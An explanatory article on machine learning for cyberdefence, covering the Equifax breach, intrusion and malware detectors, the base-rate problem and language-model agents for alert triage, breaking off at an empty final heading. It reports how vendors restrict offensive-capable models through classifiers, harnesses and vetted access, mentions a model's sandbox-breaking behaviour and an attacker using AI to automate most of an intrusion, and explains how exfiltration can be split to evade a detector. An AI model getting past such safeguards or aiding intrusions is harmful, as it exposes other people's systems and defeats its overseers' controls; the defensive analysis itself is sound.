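# Narrow AI for cybersecurity: detecting attacks, discovering new ones, and the limits of protecting one domain at a time

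## What is a narrow AI security tool?

A narrow AI security tool is a program that uses machine learning to do one job in computer security. It might pick out fraudulent email, flag an intruder on a company network or search software for flaws. A machine learning program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Some of these tools recognise attacks already under way. Others look for weaknesses and new methods of attack, so that defenders can find them before criminals do.

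*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100 experts helped guide, defines narrow AI as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones. Its examples include playing chess, ranking search results and classifying animal species. By contrast, general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, can do many different kinds of task.

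An AI system that works only on computer security is not necessarily narrow. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of that type to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact. The same reasoning could apply to a security tool. Some of the strongest security tools of 2026 are general-purpose models that their makers have restricted to security work, and "narrow" means something different when people apply it to them. Knowing how a break-in happens helps explain what the restrictions are for.

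### An ordinary intrusion

In 2017 attackers broke into Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records, and accessed the personal information of at least 145.5 million people. That figure comes from *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The case is old, but the attack was mostly ordinary, and outsiders know its stages unusually well.

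The attack on Equifax began with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in a design that an attacker could use. The flaw was in Apache Struts, a software package on which Equifax ran some of its web applications. A vulnerability that is still unknown to the people who could fix it is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to deal with it. Once they know, they can issue a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. This was not a zero-day attack, because the Struts flaw had become public on 7 March 2017. According to a chronology from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax the next day, and on 9 March the company's security team emailed staff to tell anyone running Struts to install the patch.

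Publishing a flaw starts a race between defenders, who learn what to fix, and attackers, who learn where to look. Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach* reports that attackers began scanning Equifax's systems, a stage called reconnaissance, within two days of a flaw's disclosure. A detector, which is a program that labels activity or files as malicious or benign, could have registered these probes, but that alone would have been little use because any machine on the open internet receives probes all the time.

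The easy remedy at this point was the patch, but Equifax never installed it on the system that mattered, an online portal where consumers disputed their records. eSecurity Planet's *The IT Security Mistakes that Led to the Equifax Breach* reports that the person responsible for the portal did not get the instruction to patch it. SecureWorld says this was because the company's mailing list for such warnings was out of date. Equifax's own systems also failed to find the flaw.

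On 13 May the attackers got in through the portal using an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Installing the patch at any time before then would have prevented the intrusion. The exploit would also have given a detector its first distinctive evidence of the attack, because an exploit usually has to send the server input that no ordinary customer would send.

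The attackers then found usernames and passwords that Equifax had stored without encryption, and used them to get into systems beyond the portal. Patching Struts could no longer help. Detection also becomes harder at this stage, because an intruder with a valid password looks much like an employee. Defenders have to look for unusual behaviour, such as an account suddenly querying databases it has never used. Barriers between systems also matter here. Equifax's investigation found that weak separation of its databases was one of four major factors in the breach, along with identification, detection and data governance.

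Finally, the attackers stole the data, a step security specialists call exfiltration. They took it out in small portions over an encrypted connection. Equifax had installed a device to inspect network traffic for signs of malicious activity, but a digital certificate had expired ten months before the breach, so encrypted traffic passed through without inspection, according to SecurityWeek, which drew on the GAO's account. An administrator found the fault during routine checks. Only then, after the certificate was renewed and inspection resumed, did the administrator notice system commands executing in ways that were not part of normal operations, about 76 days after the attackers first got in.

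If the device had been working, it could have raised an alert, a notice that an event looks malicious. In a large company, alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that watches the systems, decides which alerts to close and investigates the rest. Much of the AI used in computer defence is designed to send alerts to that team or reduce its work.

The Equifax case helps set expectations for such AI. A better detector relying on the same expired certificate would have had no traffic to inspect. A tool for discovering unknown flaws would have found, at best, one that already had a patch. The failures were in a mailing list and a certificate. AI might have helped with both, but only if someone acted on its output.

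### Three ways of being narrow

A spam filter is trained narrowly. It learns from messages that people have sorted into wanted and unwanted, then scores new ones. It cannot write a message, read a program or plan a break-in, and no clever request will bring out these abilities because it doesn't have them. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) note in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that the limits of early machine-learning models were often trivial to know. A model trained on images of handwritten digits, for example, could do little more than classify them. Designers of large models sometimes discover what a model can do only after they have built it, or after the public has started using it. For anyone worried about risk, the main attraction of narrow training is that it makes a model's limits easier to know in advance.

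Claude Security, a product of the AI company Anthropic, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities. It runs on a general-purpose model with strong offensive skills, but its deployment is narrow. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how it works. The customer selects a body of code that it owns, and the model returns a list of findings, each with a category of weakness, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. The customer cannot type requests to the scanning model, so it cannot ask the model for an exploit.

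The limits here come from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the results. Anthropic reasons that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model, and that a user who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less harm. That seems right, but a list of flaws in somebody else's code is still useful to an attacker, so safety also depends heavily on the condition that customers scan only code they own. Anthropic also says that it and its partners have measures against abuse to verify that the model stays within its intended scope, which a spam filter would not need.

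Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is narrow in who can use it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it shares an underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2, which is broadly available. They differ in their safeguards. In Fable, classifiers (programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden) block high-risk security work such as exploit generation and penetration testing, in which a hired expert attacks a system with its owner's permission. A less capable Claude model then answers in Fable's place. Organisations that want Mythos must apply to a verification programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

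Restricting who can use a model is, strictly, one way of restricting its deployment. It deserves a separate name because it limits people and leaves approved users with most of the model's abilities. It has also become common practice. OpenAI says that vetted defenders in its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme get fewer refusals when they ask for help with authorised security work. When the company widened the scheme in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift in emphasis from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

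AI companies can give more people access to a model by restricting what they can use it for. Business customers whom Anthropic has not vetted for security work can use Mythos 5.2 only through Claude Security, a narrow product, while vetted customers get the broad model. Anthropic began with the tightest restrictions in April 2026, when Project Glasswing gave an earlier Mythos model to a small group of organisations responsible for critical software.

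The three senses of "narrow" differ most clearly when the restriction fails. Someone who steals a spam filter gains no new kind of skill. A spammer could still test messages against the stolen copy until one gets through, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that adversaries can deceive detectors of intruders and malware (malicious software) in much the same way. Someone who gets past the harness of Claude Security, or the identity check for Mythos, gains the use of a general-purpose model that can find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Narrow training limits what the system can do, while the other two kinds of narrowness rely on a barrier to limit what people can get out of a system that can do far more.

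### How the subject entered AI safety

People were automating computer security long before AI safety researchers took an interest in it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace one line of work back to the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, sought systems that would find and exploit vulnerabilities without human help. AI safety researchers mostly studied AI systems themselves, asking whether they pursue the goals their makers intended and how they behave in situations they were not trained for.

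Hendrycks and colleagues brought the two together in 2021 in a research agenda with four parts. The first three, robustness, monitoring and alignment, concern the machine-learning system itself. The fourth, which they called systemic safety, concerns the system's surroundings, and its first item was the use of machine learning for cyberdefence.

They gave several reasons. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who exploits an ordinary flaw could take control of an autonomous machine, however well it was aligned. Some models may be too dangerous to spread, so they need to be kept on computers from which nobody can steal them. And machine learning might make attacks easier. Hacking took specialised skill in 2021, but it might take much less if someone could fine-tune a capable model for it (train it further on that one task), and power grids were among the possible targets.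 In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author discussed many of the same research areas in terms of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They explained that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk.

The 2021 paper called the severity of the threat from automated attacks speculative, but it is less speculative now. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2025 report from one AI developer that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions.

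Hendrycks and colleagues also asked researchers to concentrate on "clearly defensive" techniques, and listed detecting intruders, recognising disguised malware, finding vulnerabilities in code and writing patches. The first two fit that description well enough, but finding vulnerabilities does not, because attackers need the same result. Such work is dual use, meaning it is equally usable for defence and attack. This creates a problem for policymakers, which Bengio and colleagues describe, because a safeguard that stops a model from answering security questions also hampers defenders. Restrictions on deployment and access are attempts to solve this problem.

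AI safety researchers have given relatively little attention to systems that are narrow by training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants that May, focuses on general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. This exclusion is a decision about where to spend effort, not evidence that narrow systems are safe. Nor does it show that a world relying on them would be safe, although some AI safety proposals are based on that hope.

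The two questions are how well these tools recognise attacks and find flaws, in real use as well as in tests, and whether keeping a tool narrow, in any of the three senses, contains the risk. A tool could do very well on one and badly on the other. For example, the models that find the most flaws are also the ones that have needed the most barriers from their makers.

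## How does machine learning recognise an attack?

A detector examines the traces that activity leaves, such as records of network connections, logs of what programs did, and the contents of files. Security companies searched these traces for known signs of attack long before they used machine learning, and they still do.

### Signatures

A signature describes something that defenders already know is malicious. The simplest kind is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that practically no other file shares. When a security company identifies a malicious program, it adds the program's hash to a list, and antivirus software on customers' machines checks new files against that list. Other signatures describe a sequence of bytes inside a file, or text in a web request that only a particular exploit would send. A signature for the Struts exploit could have raised an alarm at Equifax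 on the first day of the intrusion, if the inspection device could read the traffic.

Signature matching is fast, it rarely flags anything harmless, and an analyst can see why an alarm went off. But changing a single byte of a file changes its hash. In May 2026, Microsoft researchers found a variant of LOTUSLITE, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a machine) already documented by the security company Acronis. The variant behaved as Acronis had described, but its file names were different and its hash was not on Acronis's list. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, a post from June 2026, reports that 1 of 72 security vendors flagged the file on 28 May, and 7 of 70 a week later. The counts come from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. Those products use more than signatures, so some of their other methods missed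 the file too.

### Classifiers trained on labelled traffic

In supervised learning, people supply examples labelled "attack" or "benign", and a program searches for a rule that separates them. For network traffic, the raw data are packets, the small units in which computers send information. Reading every packet takes a lot of computing power, and encryption hides most of the contents anyway. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes how defenders have turned to flow records instead. Network equipment groups packets that have the same source and destination addresses, the same source and destination ports (numbers that direct traffic to particular services on a machine) and the same protocol. It then writes one summary for the group, with the duration and the number of packets and bytes. Like an itemised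 phone bill, this record shows who contacted whom and for how long, but not what they said.

The detector turns each flow record into features, numbers that a model can use. Training adjusts the model until attack flows tend to get high scores and benign flows low ones. After training, the detector scores each new flow and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose that an office computer keeps a connection open to an outside server for 1,000 seconds. It uses TCP, a very common protocol, sends 100 megabytes in 80,000 packets and receives 1 megabyte. A small classifier might use four features:

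- the logarithm (base 10) of bytes sent divided by bytes received, which is 2
- the logarithm of the duration in seconds, which is 3
- the average size of an outgoing packet in kilobytes, which is 1.25
- the protocol, with 1 for TCP and 0 for anything else, which is 1

Training would normally set the weights. With invented weights of 2, 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and a starting value of −7.5, the sum is

z = −7.5 + (2 × 2) + (1 × 3) + (0.8 × 1.25) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.0

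A standard formula, the logistic function, converts this sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z) = 0.73

Whether a score of 0.73 sets off an alarm depends on the threshold. Two measures describe the effect of moving it. Recall is the share of real attacks a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign events it flags. The table gives invented results for a trial on 100 attack flows and 10,000 benign ones.

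| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | The flow scoring 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% (85 attacks) | 5% (500 benign flows) | Alarm |
| 0.7 | 70% (70 attacks) | 1% (100 benign flows) | Alarm |
| 0.9 | 40% (40 attacks) | 0.1% (10 benign flows) | No alarm |

Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so recall and false alarms go up together. A better model can improve both, but for any given model somebody has to choose between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms. Attacks are so rare that even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than analysts can handle, which favours a high threshold.

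Real detectors behave the same way. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) built a detector for malicious Windows files and chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 1% of 2,785 benign files kept out of training. On a further set of files, the detector caught 93.47% of the malware with a false alarm rate of 1.45%, slightly above the 1% limit. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 59.15%. This figure is less certain, because 0.1% was only six benign files and the threshold was chosen from the test results themselves.

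The flow example also has a problem that no threshold will fix. A nightly cloud backup could produce exactly the same record as a theft and get the same score. Thieves can also split the data, as they did at Equifax. If they send 1 megabyte at a time over 10 seconds, with 0.1 megabytes coming back and packets of the same size, each flow scores less than 0.05 and falls below all three thresholds.

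El Mahdaouy and colleagues object that most of these detectors classify each flow separately, although the evidence of an attack may be spread over many flows, several machines and a period of days. Some newer models process flows in sequence. A recurrent neural network keeps a running summary of earlier flows, while a transformer, the design behind today's language models, compares each flow directly with the others in the sequence. The transformer is better at connecting distant events, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence's length, which is a problem on a busy network.

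### Detectors that learn what is normal

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary activity looks like and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so it could in principle detect a method nobody has used before.

One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Call the input x, a list of features, and the rebuilt version x̂. Training on normal traffic makes the difference between them small for normal traffic. The network has had no practice with other patterns and tends to rebuild them badly. The detector therefore flags x if

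||x − x̂||² > t

The left side is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between each feature and its rebuilt value, and t is the threshold.

A security camera's traffic might be described by two features, packets per second and bytes per second, each scaled from 0 to 1, that normally rise and fall together. An autoencoder that has room for only one number can store their average and use it to rebuild both. If the features are 0.8 and 0.8, the average is 0.8 and the error is zero. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which exceeds a threshold t of 0.05 and sets off an alarm. Either value might be ordinary by itself, but together they indicate a flood of nearly empty packets, which is unusual.

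*Kitsune* (2018) applied this method with a group of small autoencoders instead of one large one, which made the detector light enough to run on simple network devices. Its tests included a working network of surveillance cameras, which suit the method because they do much the same thing all day.

People are less regular. A new employee or a software update can look strange to an anomaly detector without doing any harm. A detector can also mistake an attack for normal activity. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied detectors with data from two commercial security services, points out that attackers may already be inside a system when its owner installs the detector. The detector then learns during training that the attackers' activity is normal.

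### Linking events into a graph of causes

An intrusion like the one at Equifax is a chain of events. A web server starts another program, a program reads a file, and someone logs in to a database. Each event can be harmless on its own, but the sequence is much more suspicious. Some detectors try to capture it with a provenance graph, a map of which event led to which.

*PIDSMaker* (2026), which describes software for building such detectors, defines the graph's nodes as things like processes (running programs), files and network sockets (the endpoints of connections). Each edge is a timestamped interaction between two nodes, such as a process reading a file. The information comes from the operating system's logs, and the graph can grow to millions of nodes on a working system.

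Once the software has built the graph, a detector can search it with rules written by experts. Many recent detectors use a graph neural network, which gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of its neighbours. After a few rounds, the numbers for a process also reflect what started it and which files it touched. The network trains on benign activity by predicting parts of the graph, such as a node's type or the type of interaction between two nodes. Poor predictions on new activity count as anomalies, much as poor reconstructions do in an autoencoder. *Kairos* (2023) also assembled the anomalies into short graphs of an attack for an analyst to read.

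*SecTracer* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole network. Each node is a computer, and each edge records an attack that succeeded, failed or was blocked. An administrator selects one computer, and the program follows the edges outwards from it until it finds no more. This would help an investigator who knows which database the attackers stole from but not how they reached it.

Xiao and colleagues ran five graph-based detectors on a staged attack on a Windows machine. In the version of the graph that four of the detectors used, 44 nodes were malicious and 23,573 were benign. Kairos flagged 42 of the malicious nodes and 2,821 benign ones, while Orthrus flagged one malicious node and about three benign ones. Much of the difference in how many malicious nodes they caught came from their thresholds, the scores above which they flag a node. The two were similarly reliable at scoring malicious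 nodes above benign ones. The researchers measured this independently of the threshold, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and Orthrus got 0.968 and Kairos 0.944.

It is also debatable how many of the 44 nodes a detector needs to find. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis et al., 2026) distinguishes raising an alert from reconstructing an attack. One correct alert may be enough to start an investigation, but an investigator must then work out what else the intruder touched. Several of the systems tested raised alerts successfully but gave too little context for this reconstruction.

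They also tried a much cruder detector, which listed the program names and locations in the training data and treated anything else as suspicious. On four public datasets, it matched or beat the learned models they selected on key measures at a fixed threshold. The researchers' own larger model clearly beat the other learned systems at ranking and recovering malicious nodes only on the dataset with the richest event descriptions. These results may owe a good deal to the datasets, but they are still a reason not to assume that a graph-based detector has learned about causes. It may be relying mostly on unfamiliar program names. An intruder who uses only programs already on the machine would get past the list.

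### Recognising malicious files

Files get similar treatment, except that a defender can use static analysis to examine a file without running it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. These cover its size, how random its bytes look, the layout of its sections, the details of its digital signature, and whether it contains any of 76 telling strings or patterns of text. The classifier is a set of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests on these numbers. Training adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

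Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on 52 weeks of files, both Windows programs and other formats, and tested it on the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 1%. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected at first. A combined measure of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks), on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.572 on a test with these evasive files. Part of the drop arose because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of the harder one, which lowers precision. But malware from 75 families absent from the training data made up an even smaller share of its test, and the score there was 0.899. This suggests the evasive files were harder to detect than malware from new families in general.

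Language models can also help read static evidence. Basciano and colleagues gave one model a text description of each file, with facts about its structure and some of its code. When they asked the model whether the program was malware and set a threshold on the answer, they caught 8.82% of malicious files. They caught 57.90% by asking 32 narrower questions, such as whether the program writes code into another running process, and training decision trees to combine the answers. Training a classifier on the model's internal representation of the text caught 90.90%. All three methods had false alarm rates just over 1%. A simple classifier that used the listed facts and no language model caught 88.24%, with a higher false alarm rate of 1.91%. Labelled examples seem to have mattered more here than the language model's general knowledge.

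Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage, and records what it does, such as encrypting documents or contacting an unknown server. This gets around many disguises because malware eventually has to act, but a program that detects the sandbox can delay its attack. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes MAD-AGENT, an agent that combines static analysis, sandbox runs and outside intelligence about known threats. An agent here is a language model that can choose and use tools over many steps.

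### Project Ire

The most thorough way to judge a file is to reverse-engineer it, which means working out what its code does from the finished program. This is slow work, even for skilled people. In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, an agent that attempts the whole job without human help. Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025) noted that Google had begun previewing a similar agent earlier that year.

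*Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes how Microsoft's Ire system decides whether a file is malicious. Automated tools first identify the file's type, its structure and the parts that deserve attention. Other tools reconstruct the control flow graph, a map of the order in which the program's instructions can run. A language model then examines the important functions, the units into which programmers divide code, using tools such as decompilers, which translate machine code into something closer to what a programmer wrote. Ire records each finding in a log that a person can check. A validator compares the claims in the draft report with that log and with statements from human experts, and Ire then labels the file malicious or benign.

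Microsoft first tested it on Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. Precision was 0.98, recall 0.83 and the false alarm rate 2%. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify and that were due to go to human experts. Precision was 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26, and the false alarm rate was 4%.

Recall was low, at 0.26, and Microsoft called the overall performance moderate, but all of the company's other automated tools had left these files unresolved, so each correct detection was one that a person would otherwise have had to make. The three rates together imply that around 55% of the files were malicious. Among ordinary files, where malware is much rarer, the same recall and false alarm rate would give far lower precision.

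Ire later examined the LOTUSLITE variant with decompiler tools alone and labelled it malicious in a single run. One function had a name that suggested it interfered with network traffic, but it actually changed a setting so that the malware would start at each login. Ire's report noted the name as suspicious and rightly did not claim that the program intercepted traffic. This result tells us little about how often Ire is wrong, because it covers a single file that Microsoft's researchers found by looking for samples that behaved like LOTUSLITE. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still quotes the early driver figures and says that the system "will ship" within the company's Defender organisation under the name Binary Analyzer.

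Other tests suggest that agents are improving at the underlying work. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., February 2026) reported that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 49% of tasks. Quesma's results page for the same test, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, gives 37% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

By November, researchers at the security company Intezer had used agents to rebuild the source code of a real backdoor, TinyTurla-NG, from the finished program. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that a comparison tool rated the rebuilt program 92.8% similar in structure to the original. An agent that can rebuild a program in this detail has much of what it needs to judge whether the program is malicious. Intezer advises software companies that want to keep their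 code private to use tools that scramble it, but malware authors can use those tools too.

### Where learning works best

Machine learning is very well suited to detecting spam. Filters can learn from an enormous number of examples, users label more whenever they report a message, and senders reuse the same tricks. A mistake usually does little harm, because a person can delete an unwanted message or retrieve a good one from the spam folder.

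Mass-produced malware suits machine learning nearly as well. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 malware families, but 12 of them accounted for 34% of the malicious files. A classifier trained on thousands of versions of one family has a good chance of recognising the next one. The good results on files up to 12 weeks newer than the training data suggest that the patterns last for a while. However, wrongly blocking a program that a business depends on does more harm than misplacing an email.

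A new intrusion method has no labelled examples, its inventor may use it against only a few targets, and missing it even once can be very damaging. Anomaly detection is the natural approach, but it works only if the method changes something the detector measures. An intruder who uses a stolen password and the company's own tools may change very little that the detector can measure.

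## Why are most alarms false?

Most alarms are false because attacks are rare. A detector examines so much harmless activity that even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than there are attacks. People tend to overlook this when they hear that a detector is 99% accurate. This error is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the share of all events that are attacks.

### Axelsson's calculation

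In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 log records and has two intrusions a day, and each intrusion leaves traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million are therefore malicious, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Axelsson admitted that these figures were assumptions.

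Tests of a detector usually give its recall and its false alarm rate. An analyst who has just received an alarm needs to know something else, the probability that this alarm is real, which is the detector's precision. Bayes' theorem connects them. If I means that a record belongs to an intrusion, ¬I that it does not, and A that the detector raised an alarm, then

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(¬I) × P(A | ¬I)]

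Here P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is recall and P(A | ¬I) is the false alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all records that are malicious and set off an alarm, and the denominator is the share that set off an alarm, malicious or not.

Suppose the detector never misses an attack and wrongly flags only 1% of benign records. Then

P(I | A) = 0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.01) ≈ 0.002

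The detector flags all 20 malicious records a day, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 0.2% of the alarms are real. Raising that share to about 67% requires a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which leaves 10 false alarms beside the 20 real ones.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if recall is 100% | Precision if recall is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
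| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 67% | 58% |

Recall makes surprisingly little difference to precision. The reason is easier to see if the same theorem is written with odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (recall / false alarm rate)

Before an alarm, the odds that a record is malicious are about 1 to 50,000. For an alarm to be more likely real than false, recall must be more than about 50,000 times the false alarm rate. Recall can't exceed 100%, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms. For the malware classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained, the ratio was less than 100. Files have a different base rate from log records, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap.

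A detector is nearly always correct when it raises no alarm, but this doesn't show that it works well. A detector that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.998% of Axelsson's records.

A detector doesn't need to catch every malicious record. If an intrusion left ten records and the detector had an independent 20% chance of flagging each one, it would flag at least one in 89% of such intrusions. A defender can therefore set a high threshold, accept low recall on single records and still notice most intrusions. Detectors that link events together take advantage of this, but it only lowers the recall needed on each record, and recall was not the main difficulty.

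Grouping records also reduces the number of alarms a person sees. A later version of Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, treats every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then means one false alarm a day, which somebody could easily check. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

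### What analysts can cope with

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations and paper mills and on ships. They suggested that most people would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false. He also repeated old advice for burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

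*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of alerts in today's security operations centres do not correspond to threats that need action. One of its sources is *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a qualitative study of analysts' views, so the 99% in the title should not be taken as a measured rate. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured figure from 2024, when Yang and colleagues linked only 0.01% of the network alerts at a real operations centre to true attacks.

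Many of these alarms are what Tsegai and colleagues call "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. For example, an administrator might run a tool that intruders also use. A more accurate pattern would not help much, because the suspicious pattern is there. Somebody has to find out who ran the tool and whether they were supposed to.

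Since analysts' time is limited, it makes sense to judge a detector by how many attacks it finds before that time runs out. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) did this in a simulation of a large cloud company, with a limit of ten false alarms a day. Signatures found 73% of the attacks with a limit of 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% even with a limit of 100.

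Combining weak signals about the same person or machine worked much better, especially when the system gave less weight to rules that fired often. That adjustment cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day without reducing recall. The best version also treated accounts and machines as more suspicious when they were linked to other suspicious ones, and it used rules tuned to the company. It found 71% of the attacks within the budget of ten.

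These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated company logged everything and could always tell which accounts and machines belonged together. On a set of real login records, Canale's systems found the activity of a team of hired attackers within the budget only once. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one of the better systems found within the same budget fell by about half.

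### Can an agent investigate every alert?

An analyst who suspects that an alert has a harmless cause checks what else the account or machine was doing. A language-model agent can search the logs in the same way for every alert. The hope is that agents could then triage alerts, deciding which to close and which to pass to a human analyst, with almost no human involvement.

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through software that applies detection rules. They took 1,247 alerts from the results, and 225 of these came from the attack. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for anything that might explain it, and dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst.

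The researchers tried five standard ways of organising an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct chooses each search in the light of the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine reviews its own decision and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes checking questions and answers them before settling on a decision.

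All five missed many attacks. Direct-Prompt did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification dismissed 70.2%, although it used more than six times as much text per alert.

Across the five approaches, about a third of the missed attacks followed investigations that retrieved nothing. A search can return nothing because nothing happened, or because the agent looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time, but the agents tended to dismiss the alert in either case. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. This habit looks better than it is because most alerts are benign. Of the alerts that the agents dismissed after finding nothing, 937 were benign and 211 were attacks.

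Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. The agents also didn't search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although dismissal is riskier because nobody may look at that alert again.

### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to address these faults. One agent, the Strategist, decides what to search for and commits to a verdict. A second, the Adversary, sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third, the Judge, makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches. Because an empty search is not sufficient grounds for closing an alert, the Judge may close one only if there is positive evidence of a benign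 cause or the investigation has been complete enough to justify it.

With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%). It sent 230 alerts to analysts, or 18.4% of the total, and 12 of those were false. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

Most of this gain in recall seems to have come from the way the Strategist gathers and records evidence, including its instruction not to treat an empty search as proof that an alert is benign, rather than from the argument between the agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, 92.6%. Adding the other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much text. With so few errors, the overall difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

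The sample was also easier than the headline result suggests. The attack alerts were mostly from reconnaissance, with 126 from a search for hidden directories on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Two detection rules, both triggered by error responses from a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, raised no false alarms, and beaten AIDA without a language model. This method would work poorly on a real website, where ordinary errors can trigger the same rules, but its success here shows that little of the test required distinguishing attacks from harmless events that looked the same.

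AIDA caught one of the five attack alerts outside those two groups. It missed all three from scans for services and one of the two from privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains greater privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but privilege escalation is much closer to serious harm than a scan.

A second scenario included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. Of its 337 alerts, 20 (5.93%) were attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms.

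### What the results would mean in practice

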